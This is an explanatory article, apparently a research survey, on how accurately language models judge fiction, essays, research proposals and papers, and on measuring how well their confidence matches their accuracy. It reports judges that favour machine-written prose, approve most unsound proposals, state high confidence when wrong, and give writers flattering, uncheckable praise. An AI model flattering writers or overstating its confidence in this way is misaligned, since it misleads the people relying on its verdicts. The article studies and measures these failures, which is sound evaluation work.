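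The experts agreed only moderately on single tests (kappa 0.41) but much better on how many tests a story passed overall (correlation 0.69). When three language models from 2023 applied the same tests, their answers had a correlation of about zero with the experts'. Later models do better on some tests of fiction.

Experts are expensive, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses votes instead. Its stories come from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and other users upvote what they like. Of two stories for the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counted as better. Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals were within 25% of each other. They also required the winner to be the later story, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for more time. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they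 removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner, which left 2,480 pairs.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the general models, choosing the more popular story 73% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 70% of the time, and the smallest open models 58% to 60%. Preference models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 older pairs of stories reached 78%. Half of the prompts they tried for the general models asked for a prediction of Reddit upvotes, and they kept the best prompt for each model family. Some of the 73% may therefore reflect knowledge of Reddit rather than of fiction.

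To test whether the trained judge had learned anything more general, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts. Paid readers then compared the story the judge ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%, a small margin given that the two stories were at opposite ends of a ranking of 64. The best general model was at chance on this task. A judge that matches the votes has learned what one forum's users enjoy, and people also upvote for social reasons.

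Newer general models are not obviously better. *LitBench* has no results for them, but *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several on pairs of creative texts that differ in subjective qualities such as style and emotional resonance. GPT-5.2 agreed with the expert preference 52.7% of the time, Kimi-K2.6 55.9% and GLM-5.1 59.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, agreed most often, at 63.9%. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57.2% but barely changed the others'.

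When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 46% of the pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did so on only 10.6% but was barely more accurate, so a more consistent model is not necessarily a much more accurate one.

The pairs come from a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), where 14 earlier general models averaged 53.9%. The best specially trained judge reached 81.8% on the English pairs. The texts therefore do contain enough information to predict the preferences much better than general models do. (All of these models are older than the leading ones at the end of 2026, which could do better.)

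### Learning from an editor's changes

A model can also learn to judge writing from the changes editors make. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) started with 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that expert writers had edited, each with a quality score before and after editing. They used 1,000 of these to train a writing-quality reward model, assuming that the edited version was better.

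They tested it on 4,729 comparisons from five collections. Experts made the choices in four of them and members of the public in the fifth. The table gives the percentage of comparisons it judged correctly in three of the expert collections, and the average over all five.

| Judge | Human against machine text | Machine text and expert edits | Two human writers | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
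| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 40.9 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| Pangram (detector of machine text) | 100.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 65.0 |
| Trained reward model | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 74.3 |

Pangram only estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and it got every pair in the first column right. The human text was evidently always the correct answer there, so a judge could score perfectly without judging quality. Each pair in the third column contains a passage by an award-winning author and a student's imitation of it. On these pairs, the trained model did no better than o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI. The trained model's lead comes mainly from pairs that involve machine-written prose, so someone comparing two of their own drafts would probably gain less from it than the average suggests.

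Chakrabarty and colleagues then asked nine professional writers to rank different versions of machine-written drafts. The writers agreed with the trained model on 66% of pairs, and on 72.2% when the model's scores for the two versions differed by more than a point. This is good evidence that the model learned what trained writers dislike in machine prose, such as clichés and needless explanation, but weaker evidence about human prose, which may have different faults.

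### A preference for machine-written prose

GPT-4o's 7.5% in the table is far worse than guessing. Given a human text that experts preferred and a machine-written alternative, it chose the alternative more than nine times in ten.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found a similar preference with newer machine-written stories. They took 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 100 more. Human readers and a judge model rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. The readers saw little difference, giving the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27. The judge scored the machine stories higher on every quality, with a gap of 0.70 points for novelty, compared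 with 0.15 among the readers.

The judge also gave all 100 machine stories a perfect 5 for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so those scores couldn't separate the best from the worst. On the human stories, its rank correlation with readers was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Its originality scores tended to be lower when a story's wording was harder for a language model to predict. This may reflect the same preference for machine prose, which tends to be more predictable. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, an open-source model.

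Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, asked judges to pick the preferred story out of four, so chance accuracy was 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing judge at 66.3%, and a model they trained reached 75.0%. Existing judges did much worse when the preferred story was written by a human and the alternatives by machines. For sets where all the stories were machine-written, four other language models voted on the labels and people then checked them, so a judge's accuracy on those sets partly reflects agreement with other models.

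The preference extends to research writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's reviews. Under the usual Elo formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so with a gap of 2,180 points the human review would almost never win.

Whether a model's preference for machine prose is a bias depends on whose taste is the standard. The lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment also preferred machine prose, so a judge with that preference matches the taste of some real readers. But the readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues had only a slight preference, and the judge's was much stronger. Not all models share this preference; o3 chose the human text about two times in three.

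Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers gave research papers higher scores after a language model rewrote them, even though the science had not improved. A writer who asks a chatbot to polish a draft and then asks it whether the draft is better therefore risks getting a misleading answer.

### A contest that readers judged

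The results for blog essays look much better, although they come from a single informal experiment. In June 2026, *I've Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, by the blogger philosophybear, compared model scores with the results of a contest on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, in which readers rated submitted reviews of anything other than books.

The prompt gave the model the role of a writing contest judge and two essays to score from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning a typical, competent entry. The model had to use the full range, reserve scores of 8 or above for essays that "genuinely surprised you", and reply with only the two numbers. Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus each scored every essay in ten pairings, and the essay appeared first in five of them. The other essay in each pairing was there to give the model a sense of the standard. Philosophybear averaged each model's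 scores for an essay, then combined the two models' rankings.

The sample was 57 essays of under 8,000 words: five finalists, two honourable mentions, 30 others from the top 50 and 20 from further down. The rank correlation between models and readers was 0.76. Four of the five finalists were in the models' top five, and the other, an essay on early-stage clinical trials, came 19th.

To compare this with the accuracies for fiction, a correlation r can be turned into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, if the underlying scores are roughly normally distributed:

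share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.76, this gives about 77%, slightly above the best general model on the Reddit stories. However, many of the essay pairs differed widely in quality, and readers' average ratings are less noisy than the single marks used in most tests of essay grading.

Philosophybear also estimates that the correlation would be 0.80 if the readers' ratings contained no noise, assuming 32 raters per essay and a reliability of 0.5. If 0.5 is the correlation between two individual raters, the standard formulas raise 0.76 only to 0.77:

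reliability of the average = (32 × 0.5) / (1 + 31 × 0.5) ≈ 0.97

corrected correlation = 0.76 / √0.97 ≈ 0.77

The uncorrected figure is safer to quote, but it also has problems. The sample included no winners, because those essays were too long or their authors had withdrawn them. The finalists, the honourable mentions and the 20 lowest essays had only a band, not an exact rank, so the correlation is an estimate from partial information. In the first run, 14 files contained several essays stuck together or only part of one. Philosophybear reran those and later dropped two more damaged files. Philosophybear also added Opus only after Haiku's results were in, and averaging the two raised the correlation considerably. No plan was fixed in advance, so some of that gain could be luck.

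The contest was over by then, so the essays or the results might have been in the models' training data. Philosophybear thinks this is unlikely, partly because automated tools could not retrieve the essays. To rule it out, Philosophybear proposes repeating the test on a contest that is still running.

Philosophybear says that "quality" in the readers' ratings means what readers regard as quality, and some entrants get their friends to vote. In a further test, Opus wrote a short assessment of each essay's likely reception and then predicted how the blog's readers would vote, instead of judging the essays itself. The correlation rose to 0.82, although the improvement over Opus's ordinary scores could be chance. If the improvement is real, it came from thinking about the audience rather than from reading the essays better. A high correlation shows that models can tell which essays this readership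 will like. A judge that recognised the value of an important but unpopular essay would have a lower correlation with the votes.

### Research ideas before the results are in

The experiment planned in a research proposal either can or can't test the hypothesis, however popular the proposal is. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and used a language model to extract the hypothesis and experimental plan without the results. They kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness and left out those with middling scores. This gave 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

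Twelve models labelled each proposal under two prompts. The standard prompt asked for a structured assessment. The strict one told the model to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Unsound rejected, standard | Sound accepted, standard | Unsound rejected, strict | Sound accepted, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
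| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2 | 97.2 | 72.2 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 96.1 | 89.1 | 35.9 |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 36.2 |

With the standard prompt, the models on average called 74% of the unsound proposals sound. No author was present to flatter, so sycophancy towards a user can't fully explain generous verdicts. The strict prompt cut the 74% to 19.9%, but the models then rejected most of the sound proposals too. Accuracy averaged across sound and unsound proposals was 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%. The strict prompt therefore made the typical model harsher but no better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from 62.7% to 69.3% on the same measure. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the strict prompt.

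The reviewers had seen complete papers, and disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of designs that looked reasonable beforehand. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The models can recognise gross faults, though. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models miss subtler flaws, which are the ones researchers most need a second opinion on.

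### Finished papers

Models do better with complete papers, at least at ranking them. In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) tested AIPR, a reviewing tool he made, on 300 ICLR submissions from 2026, half of which the conference had rejected. He fixed the hypotheses beforehand. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the tool scored the accepted one higher 82% of the time. It was most useful at the bottom of the scale, as the conference had rejected 90% of the lowest-scoring fifth of papers.

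Georgantas also tried a one-paragraph prompt that asked GPT-5.4 of each paper "how good it is", named the conference, and requested a score from 0 to 100 for how much the paper deserved acceptance. On a subset of 100 papers, this simple prompt ranked 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 87% for the full tool using the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. The tool's scores typically varied by 0.7 points between runs, compared with 2.8 for the simple prompt. A simple prompt can evidently get a useful answer when it specifies the audience and the scale.

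The task was probably easier than it would be in practice, because papers chosen for oral presentation, the conference's top category, made up a third of the accepted papers in the sample, far more than at the conference itself. Acceptance is also an unreliable standard. Georgantas cites experiments at another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, in which about half of the accepted papers would have changed if different reviewers had repeated the process. Human review was better at rejecting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. A model that predicts acceptance well has therefore probably learned to spot papers that reviewers find weak, which does not show how well it would recognise an important one.

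Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable result using reviews from the same conference. A detection program had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Among the 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the human scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82.2% of the time, and the AI scores did so 71.0% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the humans, because most reviews were human and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score. The committee that made the decisions also received both kinds of score, so neither is an independent forecast.

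In a separate test on 60 papers, Baumann and colleagues generated new reviews with GPT-5.1 and Claude. The AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with the human scores but at 0.49 with each other. The average score was 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from the human reviewers. Georgantas found a correlation of 0.60 between reviewers' average ratings and the scores from his tool, which ran on GPT-5.4. His sample had more papers at the extremes, which raises a correlation, and the tools and models also differed, so the 0.15 and 0.60 don't directly conflict. They show how much the apparent skill of an AI reviewer depends on the set-up.

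The AI reviews were also repetitive. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared in reviews of fewer than 1%. An author who gets that question can't assume it points to a weakness in their particular paper.

Even so, researchers who receive such reviews often find them useful. The AAAI conference supplied AI reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting and surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the 5,834 responses favoured the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and research suggestions. Baumann and colleagues add that respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The survey measures the opinions of the people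 involved, many of whom wrote the papers under review. Their answers are good evidence that the comments helped, but a review that catches a mistake in a proof can help an author even if its overall score is far too high.

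## When a model sounds sure of a verdict, how often is it right?

A chatbot can tell an author "this is clearly your strongest chapter" whether or not it is right. To test a model's confidence calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, researchers have to collect many verdicts, each with a number for how sure the model is, and compare those numbers with how often human readers agree.

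### Putting a number on overconfidence

Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of essays and states 90% confidence in every choice, but expert readers agree with only 70 of the choices. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. Real judges vary their confidence, so researchers sort the verdicts into bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and average the gaps. The result is the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

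ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. All the verdicts in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.20.

The *Brier score* skips the bins and averages the squared error of each verdict:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and o is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. In the example, each of the 70 right verdicts adds 0.1², or 0.01, and each of the 30 wrong ones adds 0.9², or 0.81. The Brier score is the average over all 100 verdicts, 0.25, which is the same score the judge would have got by stating 50% every time.

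If a judge is right on 70 of 100 pairs and states 70% confidence every time, its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.21, but its confidence doesn't help anyone pick out the 30 mistakes. A more useful judge might state 90% on half the pairs and be right on 45 of those 50, then state 50% on the others and be right on 25. Its ECE is also 0, but its Brier score is 0.17. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that a model can push its ECE towards zero by predicting its overall accuracy every time.

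### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a figure for a model's confidence in its verdict is to ask for a percentage. The model generates this percentage token by token, like the rest of its reply. The figure may reflect information about the model's reliability, but it also depends on how the request is worded.

Researchers with access to token probabilities can instead compare the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" when it gave its verdict. These measure how predictable each word was given the preceding text. After three paragraphs in favour of essay A, "A" may be nearly certain, however weak those paragraphs were. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that these probabilities rise above 0.999 when judges answer in a structured format, and that in three Qwen3.5 judges they tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

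Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. This measures how stable the verdict is, but a stable verdict can still be wrong, for example if the model always prefers the longer essay.

A sentence like "This essay is a triumph" provides none of these figures. It contains no percentage, the essay's author can't see the token probabilities, and one reply doesn't show what the next would be. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense count hedging and refusals as another signal of confidence, which people notice and interpret. But a model may leave out hedges simply because it has learned an enthusiastic style.

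*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of a model's confidence in grading students' science and chemistry answers. Seven open models decided whether each answer met a rubric item. Stated confidence had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five repeated votes and 0.235 for token probabilities. All five votes agreed 89.5% of the time, so agreement did little to distinguish safe decisions from doubtful ones.

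Even stated confidence was not very informative. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.223. The models were right about 74% of the time, so assigning 74% confidence to every decision would have scored better, at about 0.19. Of the stated and token-based confidences, 86% were above 0.8, so a teacher who trusted every verdict above that level would trust nearly all of them.

### Fourteen judges on difficult pairs

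*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026; first appeared August 2025) found much larger gaps. In it, 14 models judged 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a collection of questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows five of the judges, with accuracy in per cent and ECE in percentage points. The accuracy figures come from the runs in which the models stated their confidence.

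| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten repeats | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 34.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 53.5 |

GPT-4o was right about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance, but its stated confidence averaged close to 90%. No method was best for every judge. Repeating the judgement nearly doubled the calibration error for Claude Sonnet 4 but reduced it for DeepSeek-R1, partly because majority voting also made DeepSeek-R1 more accurate.

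These cases are deliberately hard. In one of the weakest results, Mistral-Nemo picked the right one of two answers only 20.3% of the time. This is so far below the 50% expected from guessing that the scoring may have counted unusable or inconsistent replies as mistakes, which would exaggerate the overconfidence.

Tian and colleagues also propose a new measure, the TH-Score, which looks only at verdicts with very high or very low confidence:

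TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in those ranges

With the ranges set at above 90% and below 10%, 38% of GPT-4.1's verdicts qualified, and 83.5% of those were right. The formula gives a score of 15.1, but the paper reports 7.55. The reported scores are consistently half what the formula gives, so the ranking is unchanged. The measure suits someone who wants to keep only the confident verdicts, but it doesn't test whether the percentages are accurate, because it treats 91% and 99% the same.

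The proposed remedy is to give one model the verdicts, confidence figures and explanations from several judges and let it make the final choice. With Qwen3-235B as the final judge, accuracy was 86.3% and ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 77.4% and 11.8 points when it judged alone. A simple majority vote had an accuracy of 80.0% and an ECE of 10.8 points. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times, while GPT-4o, in the same role, did so correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times. The method therefore requires a final judge that can tell good explanations from bad ones. Researchers can identify such models on JudgeBench because every pair has a correct answer.

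### Do newer models or more reasoning help?

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked ten commercial models whether each of 2,700 texts was faithful to its source, and how confident they were in their answers. Newer models were not reliably better calibrated. With a plain rubric, the calibration error rose from 8.0 points for GPT-4o to 12.7 for GPT-5.4, and from 8.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 10.2 for Sonnet 4.6. Only Google's models improved, from 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

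Warning the models about overconfidence reduced their calibration error more than switching to a newer model did. Hsiao told the judges, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations", which cut the error by an average of 4.5 points for the older models and 3.6 for the newer ones. The models had no record of past evaluations, so how the user frames the request evidently affects the percentage they state.

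Reasoning before answering made little difference to calibration. Hsiao tried free-form reasoning and also had the judges argue for both answers before choosing. Neither changed the average calibration error by more than half a point. Combining the warning with the two-sided argument raised the newer models' accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered the older models' by 1.8.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found a clearer benefit on 200 multiple-choice questions that had nothing to do with writing. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. A Brier score also improves when more answers are right, so the extra reasoning may have helped GPT-5 find answers more than it helped it recognise its mistakes.

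Hsiao also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on news summaries. On the criteria where experts disagreed most, stated confidence was more reliable for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while token probabilities were more reliable for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The choice between the two measures is disappearing as token probabilities become less available. Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google stopped providing them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for its newer models only in some configurations.

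### When readers split 60 to 40

All these measures depend on knowing which verdicts were right. Studies often treat the majority's choice as the right answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake when people genuinely disagree.

Suppose readers split 60 to 40 on each of 100 pairs of essays. One judge always picks the more popular essay and states 60% confidence. If researchers count the majority's choice as correct, this judge is always right and appears underconfident by 40 points. A judge that makes the same choices with 100% confidence appears perfectly calibrated, even though 40% of readers disagree with each verdict. If researchers instead compare each verdict with the choice of one reader picked at random, both judges should be right about 60% of the time, so the first appears well calibrated and the second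 overconfident by about 40 points.

A stated 60% can also mean that the model can't tell which essay readers would prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate uncertainty inherent in the question from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. An essay's writer would respond to the two differently, because a better judge might supply the missing knowledge but couldn't make readers agree if they want different things from an essay.

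Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to predict how opinion divides. Given two answers, the judge states the probability p that a randomly chosen rater would prefer answer B. Training then compares p with one rater's vote, y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, and gives the reward:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

If 60% of raters prefer B, a judge that states 100% earns an average reward of 0.60, while one that states 60% earns 0.76, the highest possible average. The judge can therefore learn to predict the split from just one vote on each of many pairs. In the experiments, one vote on each of 50,000 questions worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000.

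The training reduced the typical error in Gemma-2-9B's predicted share of votes (the root mean squared error) from about 35 percentage points to 28. Some of the remaining error is noise, since each actual share came from only ten votes. ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.088, though a simple rescaling of the original model's token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.083. After training, Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same verdict when the answers swapped places 90% of the time, up from 50%.

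However, the votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing different personas, so the judges learned to predict simulated disagreement. Li, Li and colleagues also tested them on answers that three people had judged. The trained Gemma model agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But this test used only the majority's choice, so it doesn't show whether the predicted splits match splits among real people. For essays, a developer would also have to decide whose opinions to predict, because trained writers and lay readers can prefer opposite versions of the same piece.

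### Passing on the doubtful cases

A judge with useful confidence figures can give an essay a range of scores and pass it to a person if the range is wide. Karim, Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Beyond the Score*, produced such ranges with *conformal prediction*, which keeps every score whose probability is above a cut-off. If the probabilities for scores of 1 to 5 are 0.01, 0.04, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20, and the cut-off is 0.10, the judge returns "3, 4 or 5". They set the cut-off using human-scored essays, so that the range contains the human score at least 90% of the time.

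On school essays with 11 possible scores, a trained Llama-3 model returned a set of 2.8 scores per essay on average, and the set included the human score 91% of the time. The model's single best guess matched the human score only 54% of the time. The 90% target for the sets holds on average for essays like those used to set the cut-off, but it can fail on a new topic or with different writers. The sets can also be too large to be useful. On Cambridge exam essays sorted into three bands, a smaller model returned an average of 2.3 bands per essay.

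Doubtful cases can also go to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a cheap judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. JEV's verdict stood if its highest probability was at least 0.9, a threshold fixed in advance. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the case without seeing JEV's answer. Of 1,610 pairs of chatbot answers, 31.5% went to GPT-6 Astra. The two models together were right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

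The right threshold depends on the material. Li, Miao and colleagues recommend choosing it on about 100 human-labelled cases of the same kind, and allowing for chance:

average difference − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

For each of the n cases, the difference is −1 if only the stronger judge was right, 1 if only the combination was right and 0 otherwise, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. If the combination loses two cases in 100 and gains none, the rule requires a stricter threshold because the left side of the formula is −0.043, even though the average difference of −0.02 looks acceptable. With this rule, JEV passed on 74% of cases in two new sets of difficult questions, and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly.

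Confidence figures may also need a different correction for each kind of task. Li, Miao and colleagues rescaled JEV's probabilities using a small labelled sample, which improved the fit on one collection and worsened it on two others. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction fitted on one task carries over to another, which earlier studies of judges had not tested.

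Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge can't fix errors made with high confidence, and polished writing seems to cause some of these errors. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was the more elaborately written one, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was. The stronger judge may also make the same mistake, as GPT-6 did on 15 of the 75 JudgeBench pairs that JEV got wrong.

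The method failed on 200 general chatbot responses that judges had to assess without a source text. Human labellers judged that half of the responses contained fabricated material. JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 91%, and GPT-5.4 was right 56% of the time with an average confidence of 96%. JEV was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Spotting fabrications is a different task from judging prose, but a chatbot that receives only an essay similarly has no source to check it against. Passing such a case to a stronger model would not help if that model were also guessing, so a person would have to decide.

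### Reporting calibration with every result

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every evaluation should report calibration next to accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time, the one that is less confident in its mistakes is more useful. They found no calibration figures in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They propose adding a calibration column to leaderboards and having reviewers treat missing calibration figures as a flaw in the method.

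This would take little work for multiple-choice questions or code, where researchers already know which answers are right and can ask the model for a percentage. A column for ECE alone could still mislead readers, because a model can score well on it without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Reporting the Brier score as well would help.

Calibration is harder to measure for verdicts on essays, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense leave open-ended text as a problem for further research. "This is a powerful essay" comes with no probability, and no event would settle whether it was right. An author can instead ask for a prediction, such as the chance that at least three of a magazine's five editors will vote to accept the piece. The editors' votes then settle the outcome, and over many submissions the magazine could measure the model's calibration. Asking how many of the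 five will vote yes would be better, because a yes-or-no outcome treats a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one.

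## How much should a verdict change a writer's mind?

A writer who shows an essay to a chatbot usually already has some idea of how good it is, and the reply is evidence that should raise or lower that estimate. The size of the change should depend less on how warm the reply is than on how often the same model is just as warm about essays that don't deserve it.

### Praise as evidence

Let E mean that the essay is excellent and V that the model praises it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of E once the praise has arrived:

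P(E | V) = P(V | E) × P(E) / P(V)

The same theorem gives P(not E | V). Dividing the first by the second removes P(V) and leaves a rule about odds:

P(E | V) / P(not E | V) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(V | E) / P(V | not E)]

The first bracket is the odds, before the verdict, that the essay is excellent. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the verdict is if the essay is excellent than if it is not. If the ratio is 1, the verdict doesn't change the odds, however enthusiastic its wording.

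In an invented example, one essay in ten is excellent, and a model praises 90% of the excellent essays and 60% of the rest. Out of 1,000 essays:

| | Praised | Not praised |
|---|---|---|
| 100 excellent essays | 90 | 10 |
| 900 other essays | 540 | 360 |

The model praises 630 essays, of which 90 are excellent, so praise raises the chance that an essay is excellent from 10% to about 14%. The odds rule gives the same answer, because the likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 6. A stricter test, also invented, passes 80% of excellent essays and 20% of the others. It misses more excellent essays than the model does, but its likelihood ratio is 4, so a pass raises the chance to about 31%.

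The first model's failure to praise an essay is stronger evidence than its praise. If it doesn't praise an essay, the chance that the essay is excellent falls to 10 in 370, or 2.7%. The model is four times as likely not to praise an ordinary essay as an excellent one, but only one and a half times as likely to praise an excellent essay as an ordinary one. The absence of praise is also the stronger evidence for any other model that praises more than half of ordinary essays and a larger share of excellent ones.

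When Ho and colleagues tested models on research proposals, the models approved an average of 91.8% of sound proposals and 74% of unsound ones. Approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of only 1.24, while rejection was about 3.2 times as likely for an unsound proposal as for a sound one. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, so its rejections had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no evidence of whether a proposal was sound.

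Criticism has to be rare as well as negative to be informative. Many chatbots end a glowing reply with a suggestion or two. "The ending could perhaps be tighter" carries almost no information if the model writes it about every ending.

A writer who plans to be encouraged by praise also has to accept in advance that a lukewarm reply would be discouraging. In the first example, the writer gets praise 63% of the time, which raises the chance from 10% to 14.3%. The other 37% of the time there is no praise, and the chance falls to 2.7%, which is a larger change. The average of the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is the original 10%.

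### Claims that a writer can check

A reply usually contains more than a general verdict. Suppose the chatbot tells the writer with the essay on free buses that she has misquoted the city's budget, that she never explains who would pay, and that readers will lose interest halfway through. It adds that the essay is better than most professional opinion writing and is publishable.

She can settle the first claim by opening the budget. The model's past accuracy on budgets then no longer matters, because she is relying on the document. A model can still be useful when half the errors it reports aren't real, if each one takes only a minute to check.

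The gap in the argument takes more judgement to check. She can search her essay for a sentence about funding, but she may find one and think it sufficient because she already knows what she meant. Someone who doesn't know her plan can better judge whether the sentence explains it. Still, the chatbot gave reasons for its criticism, and she can assess those without deciding whether to trust it.

The claim about readers is a forecast, and she could test it by giving the essay to five people and asking them to mark where their attention wandered. If four of them mark the same page, that supports the forecast, at least for readers like those five.

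Her rank among professionals is much harder to check. The claim doesn't specify which professionals, and to test it fairly she would have to draw twenty columns at random, remove the names and persuade readers to rank them alongside her own piece. Almost nobody will do this, so a chatbot can repeat such a claim to thousands of writers without any of them finding out that it is false.

Calling an essay "publishable" is a forecast only if the verdict names a magazine, because some website will publish nearly anything. Even then, one decision may reveal very little about the essay's quality. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the magazine accepts 10% of excellent essays and 1% of others. The writer would learn a lot from an acceptance, which multiplies the odds that her essay is excellent by 10, but almost nothing from a rejection, which multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91.

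A comment can also seem useful without improving the essay. The forum post *"Messy" tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* distinguishes the skill of giving feedback that impresses the writer from the skill of making the text work better on its readers. Developers can observe the first almost at once from the writer's reaction. The two skills probably go together to some extent, but according to the post the link could be weak, and a writer would be just as impressed either way.

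### Asking again, or asking another model

A second opinion multiplies the odds again if its errors are independent of the first one's. If three independent models praised the essay, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the chance that it is excellent would rise from 10% to 27%. If the second and third models only repeated the first one's mistakes, the chance would stay at 14%, the same as after the first verdict alone.

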